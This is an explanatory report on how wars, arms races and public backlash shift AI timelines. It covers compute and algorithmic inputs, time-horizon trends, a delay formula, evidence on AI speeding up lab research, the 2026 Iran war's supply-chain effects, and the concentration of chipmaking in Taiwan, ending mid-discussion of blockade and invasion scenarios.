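# How wars, arms races and public backlash change the pace of AI development

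## What sets the pace of AI development

The pace of AI development is how quickly the most capable AI systems improve. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines extend a trend in computing power or test scores, on the assumption that the world will stay peaceful and permissive enough for the trend to continue. But a war could cut off the supply of chips. Rival states could enter an arms race, each raising its spending because the other does. Backlash, meaning public opposition strong enough to make politicians restrict AI or its infrastructure, could stop construction or halt training.

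One can estimate how a war, arms race or public backlash changes an AI timeline by comparing the dates when AI would reach a milestone with and without the event. The pace expected without the event is the baseline. The difference between the two dates, in months, is the delay, or the gain if the milestone comes sooner.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To build one, a company raises money and buys or rents chips in data centers. Its researchers test ideas in experiments, keep what works, and then commit a large block of chips to the main training run. The company then trains and tests the model further, and sometimes releases it to the public.

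Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models, is the easiest input for outsiders to count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A developer divides its compute among training runs, experiments, AI tools for its own staff and service to customers. When chips run short, it can choose which of these to cut, so a 10% shortage doesn't necessarily reduce training by 10%.

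Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more ability from the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats an AI model's ability as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. Doubling A therefore raises ability as much as doubling C. In the paper's main model, A rises only as fast as experimental compute allows, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Compute then affects ability both through the training run and through the experiments that improve the methods.

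Researchers disagree about how much skilled labor matters beyond compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main model and add it only in an appendix. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labor and experimental compute equal weight. On that assumption, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labor.

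Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, was responding to a finding by METR colleagues who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They judged that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Faster growth in compute was not the cause. A hiring spree or a large amount of new data may have started the speed-up, but Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that neither can explain why it has lasted.

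If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose methods and training compute used to contribute one unit each. Doubling the total from two to four then requires three units from methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times the labor, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

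That chain depends on evidence that is mostly not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the investigators found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

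Even at OpenAI, though, research labor now depends partly on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. Researchers were also asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about headcount, the median was 40%. These are only survey answers, but they are a rare attempt to estimate an exchange rate between inputs. They also suggest that a chip shortage would now reduce the supply of research labor as well as limit training and experiments.

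Money affects AI development mainly by paying for compute and people. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. This revenue pays for more chips, which help companies build better models, and those models bring in more revenue. An event that frightens customers or investors can therefore slow research even if it doesn't directly affect any laboratory.

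Legal permission is an unusual input because a lack of it stops work, but having more of it does not make a model any better. A data center needs building permits and a power connection. Chips that cross borders may need licences under export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. A law could also require approval before a company trains or releases a model.

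Disruptions to different inputs also affect development at different speeds. A ban on training would constrain developers from the day it took effect. Losing a fab, a factory that makes computer chips, would leave every installed chip running and only reduce the number added in later quarters. There is also a delay between obtaining compute and finishing a model, as Whitfill and colleagues note.

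### How researchers measure the pace

Forecasters rely heavily on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, from one-second choices to 30-hour projects, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then gave the tasks to AI models and plotted a fitted curve of each model's success rate against human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

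A model with a two-hour horizon by definition fails half of two-hour jobs, so it is not dependable on them. The horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Part of the difference from the earlier estimate of seven months comes from which years and tasks are included in the fit. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for models since 2024. These differences have a large effect on forecasts. Going from a 27-hour horizon to 167 hours, which Kwa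 and colleagues count as a month of work, would take about 18 months if horizons doubled every seven months, but about nine and a half months if they doubled every 3.6.

| Trend | Doubling time | From 27 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 18 months |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9 to 10 months |
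| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8 months |

The choice of trend line alone moves the forecast date by ten months. Much of that difference cancels out if the forecasts with and without the event use the same trend line. An estimate that takes the two forecasts from different sources can be wrong by ten months, in addition to any error in judging the effect of the war or law.

The other common measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. In scores that Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 154. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The 20-point rise from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2 took about a year, while the 20-point rise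 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took 14 months. The best score had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a technical change could explain the acceleration without any war or law, so anyone who credits an event with a change of pace has to rule out causes of this kind.

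Both measures favor work that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that top Epoch's index, on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap is widening. The slope of a trend may still be informative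 when its level is wrong, but companies may wait much longer for an AI that can take over a month of somebody's job than for one that reaches a one-month horizon on a test.

### Four distinctions

If all progress stops for three months and then resumes at the old rate, every later milestone arrives three months late. A lasting slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. At three quarters of the baseline pace, a milestone that was one year away arrives four months late, and one that was three years away arrives a year late. A halt may delay milestones by less than its own length, because chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime and allow a burst of catch-up growth.

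The pace of development can also differ from the pace of public releases. Rodriguez reports that when METR visited Anthropic, the company had three internal models better than any the public could use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the making of its successors), the newsletter writer thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Under a rule against releasing models, the public might see no progress for a year while development continued. The rule could also slow development by cutting off revenue.

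Slowing one country does not necessarily slow the world's frontier. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls could set back a country with a small share by a year without delaying the world's best model. Setting back a single company could also leave the frontier unchanged, at least in the short run, because its rivals are close behind. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI also found that no model since GPT-4, which led for roughly a year from March 2023, has stayed on top for much more than three months.

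Military AI can advance while AI in general does not. An army that adds an existing model to its targeting software changes what it can do in war without making the most advanced models more capable. But if its contract pays for a new training cluster, that may also lead to more capable models.

### Why the direction is uncertain

Wars, arms races and public backlash can each speed up or slow down AI development, so an estimate has to trace how a particular event affects inputs such as compute, electricity and research. A war might close a chip factory, but it might also persuade a government to give AI companies priority access to electricity. Two states in an arms race may each pay for more compute, then block each other's chip purchases and classify research that used to be shared freely. Backlash can lead to a moratorium (a temporary legal halt, usually on new data center applications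 or permits), which can hold back compute, but the prospect of a ban on large training runs gives developers a reason to start their next run early.

### The order of work

Suppose a country that makes a fifth of the world's new AI chips stops exporting them for six months.

1. Fix the milestone and the baseline. As thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complains, people who argue about timelines often mean different things, such as AI that can fully automate AI research or AI that can do every digital task. Here the milestone can be a 167-hour time horizon in any developer's hands, released or not, and the baseline a doubling every 3.6 months.
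2. Find the input that the event affects. It is compute, and only the new part of it. Chips already in data centers keep working.
3. Size the change. If quarterly additions have always grown 2.5 times a year and no chips have retired, losing a fifth of two quarters' additions leaves the world's total about 7% below its baseline level at the end of the halt. That is far less than the 20% a headline would give.
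4. Convert the change to months, using a rule that ties growth in compute to growth in ability.
5. Allow for responses. Buyers draw down stocks, other fabs add shifts, and developers move chips from customer service to research. Some responses make matters worse, as when other countries begin to hoard.
6. Combine the result with other events, weighting each by its probability. Delays from separate events do not simply add up: a moratorium on new data centers costs little in a year when there are no chips to put in them.

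## Turning a change in compute into months

Forecasters can make little use of a 7% shortfall in the world's chips, like the one left by the six-month export halt above, until they convert it into months of delay. Whitfill and colleagues published the theory behind the usual conversion in November 2025. It leads to a simple rule, but the rule depends on an assumption that looked safer in 2025 than it does now.

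### From chips to time horizons

The theory has two equations. In the first, an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the methods A. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of growth, describes where better methods come from:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much faster methods improve when researchers can run more experiments. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

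Methods can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. Experimental compute therefore has to keep growing to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a company stopped adding chips for experiments, its methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

To join the two equations, Whitfill and colleagues need one more number, here called γ: the percentage rise in the time horizon that comes from 1% more effective compute. They estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same methods, gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then:

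growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from history that γ is constant. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both followed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and if γ had drifted, the line for horizons should have bent. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if the growth rate of either one changed. Research staff and revenue also grew over those years. The claim that compute causes the growth comes from the second equation, which they chose partly for its plausibility and partly to keep the mathematics simple.

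### A test on two model families

The first equation is easier to test. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models chosen because the models within each share the same methods but differ in training compute. If the equation holds, each family's horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, and both lines should have the same slope. The researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran METR's own tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does.

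They fitted one shared slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on its line. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

The points flattened out at the top, possibly because all three sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised R² to 0.949.

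A slightly curved line fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. If the curve is real, a compute slowdown delays progress more, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues used these results to forecast that the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by two years with the straight line and seven with the curve.

The evidence covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. They also have no comparable test of the second equation, which is the larger gap because that equation matters most in a shortage. The theory implies that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, close to an earlier estimate by other researchers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37.

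### Why the 2033 date has aged

Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

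The forecast assumed that time horizons double every seven months. If they instead double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues now report, public models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon by about September 2027. The projected slowdown, which begins in 2028, would then come too late to delay that milestone, whereas it would delay it by four years under the original assumption.

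### The delay rule

For a temporary shock, the theory reduces to a short formula. If compute grows at half its normal rate, each calendar month brings half a month's worth of normal progress. The rest is lost, and it stays lost if growth then returns to its old rate:

delay = duration × (1 − new growth rate ÷ old growth rate)

Suppose growth in compute falls to a quarter of normal for 24 months. Developers make six months' worth of progress in that time, so every milestone after normal growth resumes arrives 18 months late.

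Growth rates have to be measured in doublings per year, not percentages. If compute quadruples one year and only doubles the next, its growth rate falls from two doublings per year to one, which means a six-month delay. Comparing 300% growth with 100% growth would wrongly give a delay of eight months.

The export halt works out to about one month, because the world's stock of AI chips was growing 2.5-fold a year, and growth at that rate makes up a 7% shortfall in about that time. Often the easiest way to use the rule is to find the gap an event leaves and calculate how long normal growth takes to fill it.

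Even one month may overstate the delay, because the rule assumes that compute resumes its old percentage growth from a lower starting point. If the fabs instead return to their planned output, the missing chips become a shrinking share of a growing stock. A year later the shortfall is 3% and the delay is under two weeks. The delay stays at a full month only if the event also delayed the expansion of production, for instance by stopping work on new fabs.

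A compute shortage also slows the improvement of methods gradually, over months, because researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they have. A milestone just after a short shock may therefore slip by less than the rule gives, with the rest of the delay coming later. A developer can also protect its next training run by cutting experiments instead. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of research compute. A company could then double its training compute by cutting experiments by only a ninth, but its methods would later improve more slowly.

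The delay from a permanent slowdown depends on how far away the milestone is, because there is no duration to put into the formula. Eight doublings at 3.6 months each take about 29 months, or about 58 months at half the growth rate. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon and compares a permanent halving of growth with one that lasts a year.

| Doublings needed | Horizon reached | Baseline wait | Delay if growth halves for 12 months | Delay if growth halves permanently |
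|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 hours | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 108 hours | 7 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 432 hours | 14 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 6,912 hours | 29 months | 6 months | 29 months |

Whether the slowdown is temporary makes no difference to when the nearest milestone is reached, but it changes the date of the furthest by almost two years. Anyone estimating how a law or a war will affect distant milestones therefore needs to consider how long the restriction will last at least as carefully as how severe it is.

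### When AI does the research

The rule assumes that methods improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods at a runaway pace without needing more chips. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and public models have now reached that range on METR's tasks.

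Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens when the second equation includes the labor of human researchers. They used an estimate for OpenAI that gives labor about two thirds of the weight in producing new methods, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when labor is left out. Including labor makes little difference because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute, and because training compute also raises ability directly.

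AI agents could make research labor grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year, the loss would be roughly 30% with the same weights. But agents also run on chips, and if labor and compute slow down together, the original result holds again. AI labor can therefore make up for missing chips only to the extent that better AI models get more research out of each chip.

One extra factor brings this into the rule:

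delay = duration × (1 − new growth rate ÷ old growth rate) × k

Here k is the share of current progress that depends on growth in compute. It is 1 in the original theory and about 0.9 when human staff are included. The evidence from 2026 is mostly useful for judging how far below 0.9 it should be.

METR's investigation of Anthropic gives the strongest reason to lower k. Infobae reports that Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the pace has doubled and AI's help accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, that help supplies 40% of current progress. If none of it depended on adding chips, k would be 0.6, and the delay in the 24-month example would fall from 18 months to 11. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR also saw no sign that a lack of compute for experiments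 would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

Several reasons weigh against going as low as 0.6 on this evidence. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the theory also includes compute used for experiments. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress among compute, data and algorithms, which could settle the matter. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.

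Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to tell by how much. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

Code output is a weaker guide. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if research labor doubled, methods would improve only about 1.4 times as fast, assuming that labor and experimental compute have equal weight, as in Cotra's calculation. If methods supply half of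 all progress, the overall pace would then rise by only a fifth.

Google DeepMind's October findings are a reason to leave k close to 1. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, which is roughly what the original theory would predict.

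By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). If he is right, k should fall for Google too. His interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but it may reflect newer models.

Detailed records of what agents can do also support a fairly high k, because agents still need too much supervision to easily make up for a large shortage of chips. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's real work and nine minutes in Google's.

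*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, provides the most direct evidence on whether AI can get more research out of scarce chips. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Sherburn compared the compute each model needed with the compute the best human expert needed on each problem. A model that reached the same score with half the compute would have a multiplier of 2, as if it had twice as many chips for experiments.

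Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. For most of that time AI models were less efficient than the experts, so a laboratory with good researchers had little to gain from them. It could now gain a factor of 2.3, equal to a little over one doubling of experimental compute.

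If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow much faster than the chip supply, which doubles about every nine months. With training and experimental compute given equal weight, k would then fall to about 0.4, and the delay in the 24-month example would be only seven months. This extrapolates a long way from eight problems, each with a budget of at most 40 hours on one high-end chip. The models' final scores, unlike their efficiency, showed no acceleration. Sherburn also supplied the research problems, so the test doesn't cover the choice of what to study.

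For a shock that starts now, a range of 0.6 to 1 for k seems reasonable, which gives 11 to 18 months in the 24-month example. The upper half of that range is the better guess when the shortage also affects the chips that run research agents. For a shock several years away, the range should extend lower, because AI may by then get far more out of each experiment.

### Running the rule in reverse

When compute grows faster than normal, the formula gives a negative delay, or a gain. If growth runs at one and a half times its normal rate for 12 months, later milestones arrive six months sooner, or about four to six months sooner with the same range for k. A single large purchase is easier to treat as a surplus, the reverse of a gap. When compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, an extra 10% puts it about five weeks ahead, and even a doubling puts it only nine months ahead.

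A gain lasts only if the chips add to the total that would have been bought anyway. If a government pays for chips that a company would have bought a year later, the lead disappears when the company skips that purchase. New chips also can't bring forward a milestone that developers reach before the chips are running.

The baseline may also already include the acceleration. Twelve months at twice the old pace put Anthropic about 12 months ahead of its earlier trend. But a forecaster who uses a doubling time fitted to 2026 models has already counted at least part of that gain, and adding the full 12 months would count that part twice.

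## Wars that cut off chips, energy or money

The 2026 war on Iran tested whether AI companies could still get enough chips, energy and money when fighting interrupts trade. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Most shipping soon stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This stoppage held back about a tenth of the world's oil, a fifth of its liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. Iran also fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors and damaged several data centers.

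Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) is a forecast published on April 10, early in the war, so it can be used to check how well outsiders predict such effects. It examines each link in the supply chain, assuming that the strait would stay closed for many more months, and concludes that even then the war would not matter much to AI as a whole unless it escalated dramatically.

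### The April forecast

Damage to chip production would have mattered most. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate roughly 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. But power is a small expense for chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and other designers, used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, at a cost of around $3 billion, or less than 3% of its revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, other businesses would probably lose it first.

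Helium looked more worrying, because fabs use it to cool wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make chips. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that neon, a possible substitute, might cost 10,000 times as much. By one estimate, though, the semiconductor industry uses only 24% of the world's helium, so the two thirds of supply that remained was almost three times what chipmakers needed. They would have to outbid hospitals, laboratories and other buyers for their share, but Epoch AI expected that they could.

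The gas shock posed little threat to data centers in the United States. American export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up the American price. In Europe and Asia, operators had good reason to keep existing data centers open at almost any electricity price, because an Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centers were more vulnerable, because a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could be enough to stop a project.

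Epoch AI saw the greatest danger in the Gulf itself. Investors might avoid building there even after a peace deal, although the region was never likely to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers. Gulf governments had also become important investors in AI companies, and the war was cutting their oil income. They were investing tens of billions of dollars a year, while total capital spending on AI was heading for $1 trillion.

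### What had happened by December

The strait reopened only partly and with long interruptions. Iran lifted its blockade in June, after the two sides extended an April ceasefire. Within days, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). The United States resumed large-scale strikes on July 8, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026). MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG leave in August.

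Oil recovered much better than gas. Gulf oil exports were above 80% of their pre-war level in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). UA.News' *31 LNG tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most from Qatar* puts Qatar's LNG shipments at only 2.7 million tonnes in October, down from nearly 6.2 million in February. The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026) reports that fighting over the strait in early December was at its most intense since the summer. So the long disruption that Epoch AI had assumed did happen for gas and helium.

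TSMC nevertheless had a record quarter. From July to September its revenue was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier, and its profit rose 69%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Revenue is an imperfect guide to output because prices may also have risen. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that the company raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth from over 40% to about 44% and kept its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. Management also said that demand for AI chips was still far above what it could supply. The number of fabs limited supply, and a shortage of gas and helium had not visibly reduced that number.

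Helium came closer to causing trouble. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. By July the United States had become the main helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. CBS News reports in *Helium is way more important than you might think* that spot prices tripled and American exports rose 70%.

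Chipmakers paid more for helium and kept producing. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix saw almost no chance that the shortage would affect it. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American firm, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant. But the replacement supply is also vulnerable, because most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming and the US government sold its helium reserve in 2024.

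Amazon data centers in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after Iranian drones struck them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. These were ordinary cloud-computing centers and held few of the chips that frontier models need. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi intended for OpenAI, mattered more for AI. It was the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and in September OpenAI had still not signed a lease.

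The war never stopped work on Stargate UAE, according to an executive quoted in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The article describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the first phase had got.

The rest of the campus will probably become a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with interceptors to shoot down drones and missiles, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

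Gulf money held up better than Epoch AI had feared. State investors in the Middle East and North Africa put $102 billion into deals in the first nine months of 2026, almost 30% of it in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). The Emirati fund MGX joined financing rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Weber, Sriram and colleagues judged that the flow of capital had not slowed much yet, in *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* (2026). It could still slow, because Kuwait and Qatar have run budget deficits that they may need to cover from their state funds.

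| Part of the supply chain | Risk in Epoch AI's forecast | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian fabs | Low | Record TSMC revenue, costlier helium | Right |
| Planned data centers in Europe and Asia | Medium | Gas still scarce, effect on projects unclear | Open |
| Gulf data centers | Medium to high | Amazon sites offline, large campus redesigned | Right |
| Gulf investment in AI | High | Funds still investing | Too pessimistic so far |

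The table row on Europe and Asia may remain unresolved for a long time. Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026) cites a projection that the world's LNG supply will fall 3% in 2026, the largest drop on record, so energy costs may well have discouraged some developers from building in Europe and Asia. But a developer that gives up on a site in Germany or Japan frees its chips for a site in Texas, and Epoch AI expected the United States to absorb much of the diverted capacity.

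The war has probably delayed frontier AI by less than a month through its effect on supply, and perhaps not at all. Even if the Gulf would have held a tenth of the world's AI compute and the war eliminated all of it, with none of the chips going elsewhere, normal growth of 2.5-fold a year would fill the gap in about six weeks. The actual loss is much smaller.

### Taiwan's share of AI chips

AI companies came through the Iran war because they and their suppliers could outbid other buyers for whatever was scarce. That would not help if the chips themselves were scarce. TSMC's plants in Taiwan handle nearly all of the world's leading-edge chip fabrication and nearly all of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said in October that every leading AI chip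 still ran through TSMC's factories. South Korea makes much of the memory, but memory is no use for AI without processors.

TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, which opened in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometer chips, including some for Nvidia, in early 2025. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that these chips had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to American fabs, packaging plants and research, but they thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. If Taiwan were cut off sooner, the Arizona plant could still make wafers but might have nowhere to get the chips packaged.

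Samsung and Intel, the obvious alternatives to TSMC, run advanced fabs, but as of 2025 only TSMC was producing chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. Samsung's and Intel's fabs also use materials from Taiwan that other countries would need years to replace. Nvidia could not move an order to either company until engineers had adapted the chip's design to that company's process. For the first year or two, the supply of AI chips from outside Taiwan would probably be a small fraction of what TSMC makes now, and it would depend heavily on how quickly companies could build packaging lines.

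### Blockade, invasion or settlement

A Chinese blockade would leave the fabs standing but deprive them of fuel and materials. Gas reaches Taiwan only by sea. During the Iran war, the Taiwanese government said a major LNG producer had assured it of supplies, but such an assurance would be of little use if tankers could not dock. TSMC can afford electricity at ten times the normal price, but only if there is electricity to buy. Finished chips are light enough to leave by air, so under a partial blockade Taiwan might be able to keep exporting its stocks for a while even as production fell. Output could recover within months of the blockade ending because the machines and engineers would still be there.

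An invasion would be much worse for chip supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on AI forecasting, expects that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing in a shooting war. China might capture some technology, but much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and China would have trouble getting them to cooperate. China could also disable American fabs with cyberattacks. The United States would probably then retaliate against Chinese fabs, leaving hardly anyone making advanced chips.

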